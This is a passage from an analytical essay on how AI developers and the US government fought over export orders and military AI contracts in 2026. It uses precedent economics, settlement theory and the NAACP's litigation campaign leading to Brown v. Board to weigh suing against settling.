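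The government could have replied that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a large number of Claude's answers, a process called distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of using. It could also have argued, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, for example, software for cyberattacks. That argument would support a ban on particular answers more easily than a ban on all use of the model by foreigners.

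Anthropic could also have challenged the provisions that Lutnick cited, of which Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two. The first, section 744.22, is a regulation about military intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia and China, so it seems a weak basis for cutting off Canadians. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is much broader and was probably the government's stronger legal basis.

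Anthropic also had a possible retaliation claim, like the one it later won in California. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, and rival models with similar abilities faced no such order. But the evidence of motive was weaker than in the California case, because the warning had come from one of Anthropic's own business partners, and within two weeks the administration was also pressing OpenAI to restrict a new model.

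### Why the courts offered so little

Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Anthropic used in California to challenge its designation. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, exempts these decisions from the Act's rules on public notice and comment and from its provisions for judicial review. The section has two exceptions, but neither seems to cover an order like Lutnick's.

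A company can still ask for *ultra vires* review, in which a court decides whether an agency has gone beyond its legal powers altogether. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how rarely that works. The Commerce Department had accused Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, of using forced labour, and put it on a list of foreign companies that generally cannot receive American exports. Changji denied the accusation and argued that the statute's listing provision covered threats such as weapons and terrorism, not human rights.

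The court refused to suspend the listing. Judge Katsas, who four years later wrote the decision against Anthropic, said a challenger must show that the agency plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, and an ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. He added that judges should defer further to the executive on foreign policy and national security. He also relied on a clause that lets the commerce secretary take "any other action" needed to carry out the Act, which the government could have cited to defend the Anthropic order.

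*Changji* would also have made it harder for Anthropic to challenge the June order. The court doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support *ultra vires* review at all, and the best arguments against the order came largely from regulations, including the definition of a release and the limits of section 744.22. Anthropic could have sued in California, where *Changji* is only persuasive authority, but a judge there would have faced the same statutory exemption.

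Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, argues that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision has left BIS's broad readings of "national security" more exposed to challenge. The Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. But it based the ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act's review provisions, which do not apply to most export controls, so the decision might have helped Anthropic very little. ACUS, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended in 1991 that Congress repeal an earlier version of this exemption, but Congress included the exemption in the new law in 2018.

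Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims, and an encryption researcher brought one against export rules in the 1990s. A free speech or retaliation claim would therefore have been Anthropic's most promising basis for a lawsuit, but the company would have had to prove more than that the government had misread its own rules.

One customer did sue: Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, whose Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). One of Legion's arguments, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, was that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. Legion filed on 23 June in Washington, where *Changji* binds the trial judge. The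 government lifted the order a week later, which probably made the case moot.

### What the export deal left open

No court has decided whether the Commerce Department can use a private letter to take an AI model off the market. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* raised this complaint after the partial release. The issue was still unresolved after the full release, so the government kept a power it had used successfully without having to defend it in court.

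Officials soon influenced other releases. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing and deliberately avoided a licensing system, but by the end of the month both leading American developers had let officials decide who could use a new model. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the administration had not revealed how it would choose the companies allowed to use Mythos.

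Both developers objected to this way of working. Anthropic wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* about Fable 5's expected return, OpenAI said that government control over access should not become "the long-term default". Neither rejected oversight altogether. Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

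The government's defence is that it acted quickly and then relaxed the restrictions just as quickly. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, said officials had "worked diligently" for two weeks to protect both security and American leadership in AI. There is a reasonable case for this approach, since an attacker could use a serious jailbreak long before an agency finished consulting the public on a new rule. A letter can also apply to one model, allow exceptions for trusted users and be withdrawn when the developer fixes the problem, whereas a badly written regulation might last for years.

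That argument justifies emergency action better than it justifies this order. Even in a hurry, the government could have told Anthropic what evidence it had, set a review date and exempted allies from the ban. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while testing the models. Other companies also had to prepare for orders they could not predict. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find out which of their software depended on advanced models and which foreign employees had access to those models.

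### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI's contract lets the military use its models "for all lawful purposes", a principle Anthropic had refused to accept. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it nevertheless kept three "red lines": its models may not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions like those in a "social credit" system. Anthropic had insisted on the first two.

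The clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. It stops the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Department's policy allowed a weapon to fire without human approval, this wording would not prevent it. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Department could not loosen the limits by rewriting its policy. The clauses OpenAI published only partly support this. They cite the Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the ban refers to law and policy without a date.

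OpenAI obtained firmer language on surveillance after announcing the deal. The original clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for constrained monitoring. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including tracking people with personal data bought from companies. The Department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The ban covers only intentional surveillance and begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". Even so, within three days of ordering Anthropic's designation, the Department had conceded part of what the company wanted.

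To enforce the contract, OpenAI relies heavily on how it supplies the models. They run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI operates and can update, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. This should give OpenAI a better chance of noticing a violation than Anthropic had. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the device. That is true of a weapon that must work without a data link, but a connected drone could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre. In that case, the filters and engineers would have to catch the misuse.

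OpenAI says it can terminate the contract if the government breaks the agreement. That right is less useful than it seems, because using it could expose OpenAI to the kind of treatment Anthropic received after falling out with the Pentagon. OpenAI's filters appear to fit the D.C. Circuit's later definition of "manipulating" a product. The Department would have trouble calling the filters an unacceptable risk while its own contract accepts them, but OpenAI could lose that protection when the contract ends.

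Critics doubted the deal from the start. Amodei dismissed its safeguards in his leaked memo, and the blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, described "all lawful use" as "highly unusual language" for the Pentagon to demand. OpenAI replied that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier contract for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also argued that AI companies should work closely with an elected government and give the armed forces the best tools. OpenAI's technical controls improve on a usage policy that nobody can monitor, but outsiders cannot check what the filters catch on classified systems or whether OpenAI would confront the Pentagon over a breach.

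### How the two deals compare

Both deals came much faster than a final judgment would have. OpenAI announced its terms on 28 February and, because it had rushed, had to strengthen them two days later. It published actual contract clauses, though only ones it selected, so competitors can copy the wording and critics can find the gaps. Anthropic published a list of promises in its own words, from which a developer could not tell what would satisfy the Commerce Department next time.

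OpenAI can rely on its contract if the government breaks its word, and it can update its filters without going to court. Anthropic's arrangement looks more like an informal accommodation that either side can abandon. The government can send another letter at any time. Anthropic could stop providing early access to its models, but that would invite another letter.

Both agreements affected other developers, though neither legally binds them. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and told officials that they should not designate Anthropic. Signing still gave the Pentagon an alternative supplier and made Anthropic's refusal easier to punish. The export deal helped make government approval a normal step before a major release. But it left the legal question open, which helps other developers. A company that receives a similar letter can argue that access to a model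 is not an export, whereas a supplier excluded under section 4713 has to start from the definition established when Anthropic lost.

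## Estimating what the rule is worth, and to whom

Anthropic sued over its designation and negotiated over the export order. Judging either choice means estimating what a ruling would have been worth to the company and to everyone else the resulting rule would affect. Writing these estimates as a calculation shows which of them the decision depends on, though it does not make them accurate.

### Playing for the rule

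*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) divides litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases over time. A divorcing spouse is a one-shotter and an insurance company is a repeat player. The spouse wants the best result in the only case they expect to have. The insurer can accept a worse result today to get a rule that will help it in hundreds of later cases. It therefore has reason to settle when it expects a bad rule and to fight, or appeal, when it expects a good one. Because courts decide only the cases that parties bring them, precedent can come to favour repeat players even if every judge is impartial.

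Galanter's best example comes from a study of American car manufacturers. Dealers who had lost their franchises could sue under the Good Faith Act. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a ruling to guide its dealings with every other dealer. Manufacturers fought cases where the dealer's facts were weak and settled those where they were strong. The dealers mostly wanted money, so they took the settlements, which left the courts with cases that favored the manufacturers.

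The US government is the leading repeat player in AI safety disputes. Galanter cites figures showing that the Solicitor General, who decides which of the government's defeats to appeal to the Supreme Court, approved appeals in only a tenth of them, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government seems to have gained little directly from this restraint, since it won about 70 percent of the appeals it brought, compared with about two thirds for all appellants. Its advantage was larger when the other side appealed, because it won 56 percent of those cases even though the party defending a lower court's decision usually lost. Galanter's source credited the government's expert lawyers, the trust they had built with the justices, and the Court's agreement with the government on the law.

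Scholars still disagree about how much repeat play matters. According to *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead" and Its Heirs*, a large body of research confirms that repeat players do better. But much of that research compares organisations with individuals, and organisations also tend to be richer. *A Classic at 25* objects that nobody has shown repeat play itself to be important. The narrower claim needs less proof: a party with many similar cases can choose which ones a court will hear, as the car manufacturers plainly did.

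An AI developer only partly fits Galanter's description of a repeat player. It will deal with the same agencies for years, but his ideal repeat player has little at stake in any one case. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose billions of dollars. A company in that position cannot treat a lawsuit as one case among many, as the government can. The government can also offer good terms to the developer with the strongest case and litigate against the one with the weakest.

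Galanter expected two repeat players to stay out of court as long as each valued the other's future business. He thought they would sue when the relationship had broken down, or when they were arguing about who was right and not just who got what. Anthropic's behaviour fits this fairly well. It sued the Pentagon after the Pentagon had excluded it, and it negotiated with the Commerce Department, which could block its next model too.

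### The calculation

A party that cares about the rule as well as the result should litigate if

q[p(G + R) − (1 − p)(H + A)] − C > S

Here q is the chance that the court decides the legal question, and p is the party's chance of winning if it does. G is what the party itself gains by winning, and H is what it loses by losing. R is the value of the good precedent a win would set, and A is the harm of the bad precedent a loss would set. C is the cost of the case, including lawyers' fees, managers' time and damaged relationships. S is the value of the best settlement available. If the other side has offered nothing, S is the value of giving in, which may be negative. The party has to measure G, H, R, A, C and S in the same units, relative to its position on the day it decides.

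The formula assumes that a case which ends undecided yields nothing but its cost, but such a case can still be useful. Anthropic's preliminary injunction protected it for five months before Lin reached a final decision, and a lawsuit can also uncover documents or produce a better settlement offer. The formula also leaves out fear of ruin. A small firm may sensibly settle a case it has good odds of winning if a loss would put the firm out of business.

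In an invented example, with all figures in millions of dollars, a developer would gain 5 by winning a case and lose 5 by losing it. The case would cost 0.5, and the government has offered a settlement worth 2. The court is certain to decide the question. If the developer ignores the value of the precedent, suing is worth 5p − 5(1 − p) − 0.5, where p is its chance of winning. This equals the settlement when p is 0.75, so the developer should sue only if it thinks its chance is higher than that. The table shows how this break-even chance changes with the value of the precedent and the chance that the court decides the question.

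| Good precedent (R) | Bad precedent (A) | Break-even p if q = 1 | Break-even p if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the developer can sue on slightly worse odds than before, even though a loss would do twice as much harm through precedent as a win would do good. With a 75 percent chance of winning, the expected benefit from a good precedent is 7.5 and the expected harm from a bad one is 5, so taking precedent into account makes suing more attractive. In general, precedent favours suing when p is greater than A/(R + A), which is two thirds here. If A were 40, that threshold would be 0.8 and the break-even chance would rise to 0.79.

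In the third row, the good precedent is worth twice the harm of the bad one, so the developer can reasonably bring a case it expects to lose. Campaign groups sometimes do this. A group with no contracts at risk and a great deal to gain from a new rule may accept much worse odds than a company would.

Halving q, the chance that the court decides the main legal question, raises every break-even figure, because the developer still pays the full cost of litigating and gives up the whole settlement. If it ignores the value of precedent, even certain victory on that question would then leave it no better off than settling. Courts have many ways to end a case without deciding the question, so q is often low.

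R and A are the least reliable figures in the formula. Suppose the developer thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, with q at 1 and R at 10. It should sue if A is 20 but settle if A is 22. Nobody can estimate the harm of a future precedent to within a tenth, so the developer should not base its decision on a result this close. The ratio between R and A matters more than their size. Halving both in the second row moves the break-even chance only to 0.70, and doubling both moves it to 0.68. A developer without good figures can still ask whether a loss would hurt more than a win would help, and by roughly how much.

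### How long a precedent keeps its value

Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, treated precedents as a stock of capital, comparable to a factory's machines. New decisions add to the stock each year and old ones lose value as laws, judges and technology change. If the stock loses a constant share δ of its value every year, its size in year t is

L(t) = I(t − 1) + (1 − δ)L(t − 1)

where L is the stock and I is the value of the precedents that courts added. A decision about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons was worth less once people drove cars.

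To measure how fast precedents age, Landes and Posner counted the citations in 658 federal appeals decisions from 1974 and 1975. Half of the citations to Supreme Court decisions were to ones less than 9.8 years old. For other courts' decisions, the figure was 4.3 years. Precedents do not lose their value quite as fast as this suggests, because appeals courts were producing more decisions each year, which made recent decisions more numerous than old ones. The lower-court decisions that judges cited in civil rights cases were on average 4 years old, compared with about 16 years in disputes over contracts and injuries.

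Citation counts are a rough guide to a rule's value. Courts may hardly ever cite a rule so clear that nobody disputes it, even though it guides everyone's behaviour. Landes and Posner thought such rules were rare.

They also expected broad rules to last longer than narrow ones, and precedents to become outdated sooner where legislatures are active. The D.C. Circuit's definition of "manipulate", for example, applies to almost any language model, so new technology is unlikely to make it obsolete, though Congress could. Lin relied partly on the fact that Anthropic could not reach a model once the military had installed it. That reasoning would help a developer much less if the military began using models that update themselves.

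The rate of ageing can change R or A a great deal. Suppose a good rule would be worth $1 million to a developer in its first year, and the developer discounts future money at 5 percent a year. The rule is worth about $10 million today if it loses 5 percent of its value annually, but only $4 million if it loses 20 percent. Ageing reduces the harm of a bad rule in the same way, so it matters most when a win and a loss would age differently. If a developer's win would rest on its own unusual facts but its loss would produce a broad definition, the developer should settle more readily than the first year's figures alone would justify.

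Landes and Posner also pointed out that litigants earn nothing when strangers cite their cases, so most litigants treat the precedent as a by-product of no value to them. They named the government as one of the exceptions, because it expects to face the same question again. The government will be a party to every challenge to an exclusion under section 4713, so almost the full effect of any ruling on that section falls on it, while a developer feels only its own share.

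### What past cases say about the chance of winning

The rate at which similar plaintiffs have won can be a misleading estimate of p. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 that the disputes that reach trial are not a fair sample of all disputes, because parties settle some kinds more readily than others. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) sets out Priest and Klein's model and the evidence that has accumulated since.

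Priest and Klein imagined every dispute as a point on a line. The legal standard is another point on the same line, and the plaintiff wins if the dispute lies beyond it. Each side knows the standard but can only estimate where the dispute lies, and therefore how likely the plaintiff is to win. They go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of that likelihood exceeds the defendant's by enough to justify the extra cost. For example, if $10 million is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides together $2 million more than settling, the gap has to be more than 20 percentage points.

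The same disagreement about the facts produces a larger gap in the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning when a case is close than when it is lopsided. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the dispute lies exactly on the legal standard, while the defendant places it one standard error towards the side where the plaintiff loses. The plaintiff then estimates a 50 percent chance of winning and the defendant estimates 16 percent, and that 34-point gap leads to a trial. If the plaintiff instead places the dispute two standard errors on the losing side and the defendant places it three, their estimates are about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, so they settle.

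As the parties become better at predicting, only disputes very near the legal standard still reach trial, and about half of those fall on each side of it. Priest and Klein therefore predicted that plaintiffs would win about 50 percent of trials, whatever the legal standard was. This holds only if both sides have equal stakes and predict very accurately. When the stakes are unequal, the side with more to lose wins more often in their model, because it settles more of its weak cases.

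Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds and note that it is often 20 percent or lower in other countries, so litigants make larger errors than the prediction allows. Priest and Klein assumed that the roughly 99 percent of American cases that never reached trial had settled, and so believed that parties predicted accurately, but judges dispose of many of those cases on written motions.

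The prediction that plaintiffs win 50 percent of trials also fails when one side knows more than the other. A defendant who knows it is at fault will accept a reasonable offer, while one who knows it is blameless will go to trial, so plaintiffs win fewer trials than they would have if nobody had settled. Models that include this difference in knowledge can produce any win rate. Most studies of trials have found rates other than 50 percent, though one found rates close to it where only about a tenth of cases were tried.

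The basic claim that trials are a skewed sample has better evidence. When experts reviewed medical malpractice files, they found that 10 percent of the claims involving a medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23 percent of the claims without one. Doctors and their insurers were apparently settling the cases they deserved to lose. Selection is not always so strong. Klerman, Lee and a colleague compared settlements with trial awards in New York injury cases and found almost no difference in value.

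If most past lawsuits against an agency have failed, that is weak evidence about an AI developer's own case. The government has more at stake in the rule than any single challenger and knows its own motives and secret evidence better. It can also withdraw an order it might have trouble defending. Commerce lifted the June export order a week after Legion LegalTech sued, and whatever the reason, no judge ruled on it. If officials often drop their weakest orders, the decided cases will make the government's legal position look stronger than it is.

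Later work suggests that win rates can reveal something about the law or the quality of cases, although Priest and Klein thought they could not. One study found that workers won a smaller share of discrimination trials during recessions, when people who could not find new jobs probably brought weaker claims. A developer should base p mainly on the statute, the court and its own facts, and use past results as a check. It should also lower its estimate somewhat if a well-informed opponent refuses a reasonable offer. Landes and Posner observed that people generally end up in court because at least one side has overestimated its chances, and a refusal might mean that the developer has done so.

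### Whose gains count

A developer that considers only its own share of a precedent will sometimes settle when others need a ruling. In the invented example, R is 20 and A is 10. Suppose these are the values for ten developers together, and only a tenth of each falls on the one deciding whether to sue. That developer will sue only if its chance of winning is above about 0.65, but the ten together would want it to sue if the chance is above 0.44. If the chance is 0.55, it will settle, even though suing would be better for the group.

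A developer may also sue when the group would rather it waited. Suppose R is 10 and A is 20 for the ten together, and no deal is available, so giving in would cost the developer 3. The developer will sue if its chance of winning is above about 0.35, but the group would prefer it to wait for a chance above 0.56. Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case was probably like this. The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic, so losing would leave it roughly where it was, while any bad precedent would fall mostly on other suppliers. Anthropic may have been right to sue given what it knew, even though the other suppliers now have a worse rule.

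The public's interest is also different, because the public does not always benefit when developers win. A ruling that access to a model is never an export would free careless companies as well as careful ones from orders like Lutnick's. A settlement that gives government testers early access to new models may protect people better than a victory for either side. But the parties can also settle on terms that suit them both and leave everyone else at risk.

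Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, made the classic case for worrying about that last possibility. He argued that many important lawsuits set an individual against a police department or a large company. He thought the American judges and academics then promoting negotiation and mediation as a kinder alternative to trials, including the president of Harvard, were picturing a quarrel between two neighbours of equal strength.

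Fiss's first objection was that the weaker side settles for too little. It may need money at once or be unable to pay for a trial, so the stronger side can offer less. Anthropic is not poor, but unlike the Commerce Department it could not wait, because each day of the order kept its best models off the market. Legion LegalTech was closer to the plaintiff Fiss had in mind.

Fiss also doubted that the people who sign settlements can speak for everyone the settlements affect. Lawyers' interests may differ from their clients', and a chief executive may settle to hide something the shareholders would want to know. Government officials are no more reliable. In 1984 the Justice Department announced it would support white city employees in Birmingham, Alabama, who were challenging an affirmative action policy. The city had adopted the policy under a consent decree that the Department itself had negotiated.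 This objection applies with some force to OpenAI's contract. The Americans whom its surveillance clause is supposed to protect had no part in writing the clause, and a later defense secretary may care less about it than the one who agreed to it.

A third problem is that a judge who is later asked to change or enforce the agreement has no trial findings about what was wrong in the first place. In 1960, a judge deciding whether a 1920 consent decree was still necessary had to work out what dangers the meat-packing industry had posed forty years earlier. Fiss added that judges hesitate to punish high officials for breaking a promise to do something no court ever found they were obliged to do.

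His deepest objection concerned the purpose of courts. He argued that judges are public officials whose job is to give force to the values in the Constitution and statutes, not just to end quarrels. When the parties settle, "society gets less than what appears". For example, settling a school segregation case might bring peace without racial equality.

Fiss's argument is strongest where the law is unclear and many people need to know what it is, as with the export order. But he focuses on the good a ruling can do (R in the formula) and largely neglects the harm (A). He had in mind *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, and a reader thinking of the D.C. Circuit's decision on Anthropic may be less eager for authoritative interpretations. Fiss accepted that society sometimes benefits when a court avoids a hard question, but he doubted that litigants, with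 their private motives, would choose the right questions to avoid.

*Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (Menkel-Meadow, 1995) counts Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer among those who defended settlement as a route to reconciliation. Replying to Fiss in 1985, they argued from a religious point of view that settlement can serve justice and community by repairing the relationship between the parties. Anthropic and the Commerce Department have to keep dealing with each other, so this view of their agreement has some merit. But "reconciliation" overstates what the agreement achieves when the department can shut off Anthropic's products by letter.

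Menkel-Meadow's own reply is more useful here. She refuses to be simply for or against settlement, and asks when and how people should settle. The parties, the courts and the public may want different things from the same case, and she doubts that anyone can write criteria in advance for which cases to settle and which to try. She had recently spent two months mediating car accident claims in Los Angeles and found that even these raised public questions, such as how the racial make-up of a jury affects what a claim is worth. The experience brought her somewhat closer to Fiss's view.

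She also points out that many settlements are public. The philosopher David Luban, whose argument she summarises, would accept settlements roughly on the condition that they are public, because secrecy deprives citizens of both the terms and the facts behind the dispute. Landes and Posner left settlements out of their stock of legal capital because settlements reveal so little about the law, but Galanter noted that they can work a little like precedents when lawyers share the details. OpenAI's published clauses serve some of the same purpose without exposing other developers to a binding loss.

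### Asking Congress for the rule

Whether a dispute is resolved in court or by negotiation, a rule for the whole country ends up depending on who happened to be involved. A week before Hegseth ordered the designation, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that the real problem was "ad hoc haggling" over questions that belonged to the legislature. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) also urged Congress to intervene.

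The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, also invoked Congress's authority. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quoted him as calling Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and objecting to any company setting policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". His argument would be stronger if Congress had passed more law on military AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Policy gap threatening Pentagon AI innovation pipeline* (2026), American policy on military AI relies largely on Pentagon guidance calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and ordinary government contracts are not designed to resolve disagreements over basic rules. A developer that wants a firmer limit than the guidance provides has to put it in a contract, as Anthropic did.

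Supporters of legislation differ over what Congress should do. The lawyer Alan Raul wants a national policy on transformative AI, especially for military uses, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026). *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. That would spare Congress from writing detailed technical limits years ahead, but require it to vote repeatedly on difficult questions. Members of Congress have begun to offer bills, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines the proposals that followed the Anthropic dispute.

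Congress has advantages over a court. It can hear from people who would never be parties to a lawsuit, set one rule for every supplier, and revise it without waiting for someone to sue. A supplier that follows a statutory limit is also harder to portray as obstructing the military. But Congress may take years or do nothing, and it may choose a worse limit than a developer could have negotiated. Repeat players also have an advantage in Congress because, as Galanter noted, they can shape rules by lobbying.

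A new statute would not end the litigation either. Landes and Posner expected a new law to produce a burst of lawsuits, because courts have not yet set precedents on what it means. The D.C. Circuit's split over section 4713 is a recent example.

A developer can lobby while it sues or after it settles, so legislation is rarely a complete substitute for either. But if Congress is likely to rewrite a statute soon, a ruling on the old wording will not last, and both R and A should be smaller. A loss in court may help persuade Congress to act, while settlements may make that less likely, since companies that have obtained tolerable terms have less reason to lobby for everyone else. A developer that is counting on Congress to reverse a loss should take its risks on statutory arguments, since Congress cannot undo a constitutional ruling.

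## Choosing the case, the client and the court

A party's chance of winning depends partly on which dispute it brings, on whose behalf, and in which court. Campaign groups have the most practice at making these choices because they can turn cases down. Many of them followed the model of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), whose campaign against school segregation led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. A developer that the government has just excluded cannot choose a better case, but the criteria these groups use can help it judge what kind of precedent its own case is likely to set.

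### The road to *Brown*

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court allowed states to separate the races as long as the facilities were equal. Southern states enforced segregation but mostly ignored the requirement of equal facilities. According to *Equal Justice*, the NAACP first outlined a legal campaign against segregated schooling around 1925, and planned to bring taxpayer suits for equal spending on black and white schools. A few years later it asked a lawyer, Nathan Margold, for a fuller plan. Margold warned against wasting money on spending suits, which lawyers would have to win one district at a time. He wanted to attack segregation itself wherever a state combined it with unequal schools.

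The NAACP may have chosen to focus on education partly because of its biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund. The NAACP had earlier campaigned against racial violence, and *The Price of Civil Rights* argues that historians have paid too little attention to the fund's role in the shift to education.

Charles Hamilton Houston, who had trained a generation of black lawyers at Howard University, took charge of the litigation in 1935 and postponed Margold's direct attack. He planned to hold the states to the promise of equality in *Plessy*, expecting that they could not afford two equal systems. He and his former student Thurgood Marshall concentrated on graduate and professional schools. Most Southern states had no law school for black students, so the lawyers did not have to prove that a black school was worse than a white one. Judges also knew from experience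 what a legal education was worth.

Lloyd Gaines, a graduate of Missouri's state university for black students, applied to the law school of the University of Missouri. At trial nobody disputed that his grades qualified him, which left race as the only reason for rejecting him. Missouri offered to pay his fees at a law school in a neighbouring state. In *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state that taught law to white residents also had to teach it to black residents within its borders. The Court held that this right was personal, so Missouri could not defend itself by arguing that few others had applied. But the ruling allowed the state to open a separate law school, and it did. Gaines disappeared in 1939 before his NAACP lawyers could show that the new school was inferior, and they had to abandon the case.

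Ada Lois Sipuel's case against the University of Oklahoma was about delay. The state again conceded that the applicant was qualified. In *Sipuel v. Board of Regents* (1948), the Court ruled only four days after oral argument ended that Oklahoma must give her a legal education as soon as it gave one to anyone else. It later explained that her case had not raised the question of whether a separate school would be enough.

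When Heman Sweatt sued the University of Texas for admission to its law school, the trial judge gave the state six months to create a law school for black students. By 1950 the new school had five full-time professors, 23 students and 16,500 books, while the university's law school had 16 professors, 850 students and 65,000 books. The Supreme Court could have decided *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950) on those figures alone, but it gave more weight to qualities "incapable of objective measurement", such as the reputation of the faculty and the influence of former students. It also noted that the separate school cut Sweatt off from racial groups that made up 85 percent of the state's population, including most of the judges and lawyers he would later deal with. Texas could not quickly remedy these disadvantages by spending more on the new school.

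On the same day, the Court decided the case of George McLaurin, a retired professor. According to DocsTeach, he had already won a place on a doctoral course at the University of Oklahoma. The university made him sit in a separate row in class and at separate tables in the library and cafeteria. He had the same teachers and books as everyone else, but the Court still found the treatment unequal because it impaired his ability to study and exchange views with other students.

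Marshall had by then asked the Court to reconsider *Plessy*. The NAACP had recruited law professors to support him in an amicus brief, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Sweatt v. Painter*. The justices declined to revisit *Plessy*, saying that they decided constitutional questions only when necessary and as narrowly as possible. Their reasoning nevertheless left the "separate but equal" doctrine with little force in graduate education.

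*Brown* extended that reasoning to children. The lower courts had found that the black and white schools were equal or becoming equal in buildings, curricula and teachers' pay, so the justices could not decide the case by comparing facilities. They cited the intangible qualities in *Sweatt* and *McLaurin*, said that these mattered even more for younger pupils, and held that separate schools were inherently unequal. They postponed the remedy for a year, then told the states to desegregate "with all deliberate speed". The NAACP's lawyers had to return to suing district by district, this time over inadequate desegregation plans.

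### How much of it was planned

Told in this order, the cases look like steps in a single plan. Schlager Group's *Charles Hamilton Houston's "Educational Inequalities Must Go!"* describes the strategy Houston announced in 1935 as "long-range" and "carefully orchestrated". The legal historian Mark Tushnet, who studied the NAACP's own papers, instead calls the campaign "more catch-as-catch-can" in *Litigation Campaigns and the Search for Constitutional Rules* (2004). He thinks that lawyers inside and outside the organisation recast it as a plan in retrospect.

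The NAACP had five or six lawyers in New York for all its legal work, and in the deep South it could find at most one or two local lawyers per state. It began with suits over teachers' pay, which went well when a school board admitted paying black teachers less because of their race. If the board claimed to pay by qualifications, the lawyers had to show that, for example, a teacher with a master's degree and five years' experience deserved as much as one with no graduate degree and twenty. Comparing whole schools would have meant inspecting their plumbing and science laboratories one by one. A flat ban on segregation seemed likely to take much less legal work to enforce, which was one reason the NAACP sought it, though it had always wanted that result.

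The lawyers could seldom choose among plaintiffs either. Tushnet (2004) points out in *Some Legacies of Brown v. Board of Education* that few black Southerners were willing to sue, since a plaintiff might have to put other plans on hold or face physical harassment. One potential plaintiff withdrew because he could not find work and planned to join the army. Recruiting clients was also legally risky. Virginia accused the NAACP's lawyers of unethically soliciting clients and stirring up litigation, and they had to go to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1963 that the First Amendment protected their work.

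The NAACP lost still more control once it filed a case. It first won against a university in Maryland, where the state courts ordered the law school to admit Donald Murray. The state chose not to appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court, so the case set no national precedent. Opponents can also make an offer that a client wants to accept. In a welfare case decades later, Mississippi gave in, which helped the plaintiffs but left their lawyers without a precedent to cite in other states. Other lawyers can also get to court first. The NAACP wanted to challenge racial restrictions on house sales in California, where it thought its chances were good, but independent lawyers brought the cases in Michigan and Missouri, and Marshall had to work hard to regain control.

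Planning still matters on Tushnet's account. Houston deliberately chose to target law schools, where a narrow win in one state usually helped the next applicant. But the NAACP reached *Brown* partly because its opponents kept appealing and defending the weakest form of segregation. A government as free to settle as the Commerce Department was in June 2026 does not have to give a campaign the same help.

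### Whose case it is

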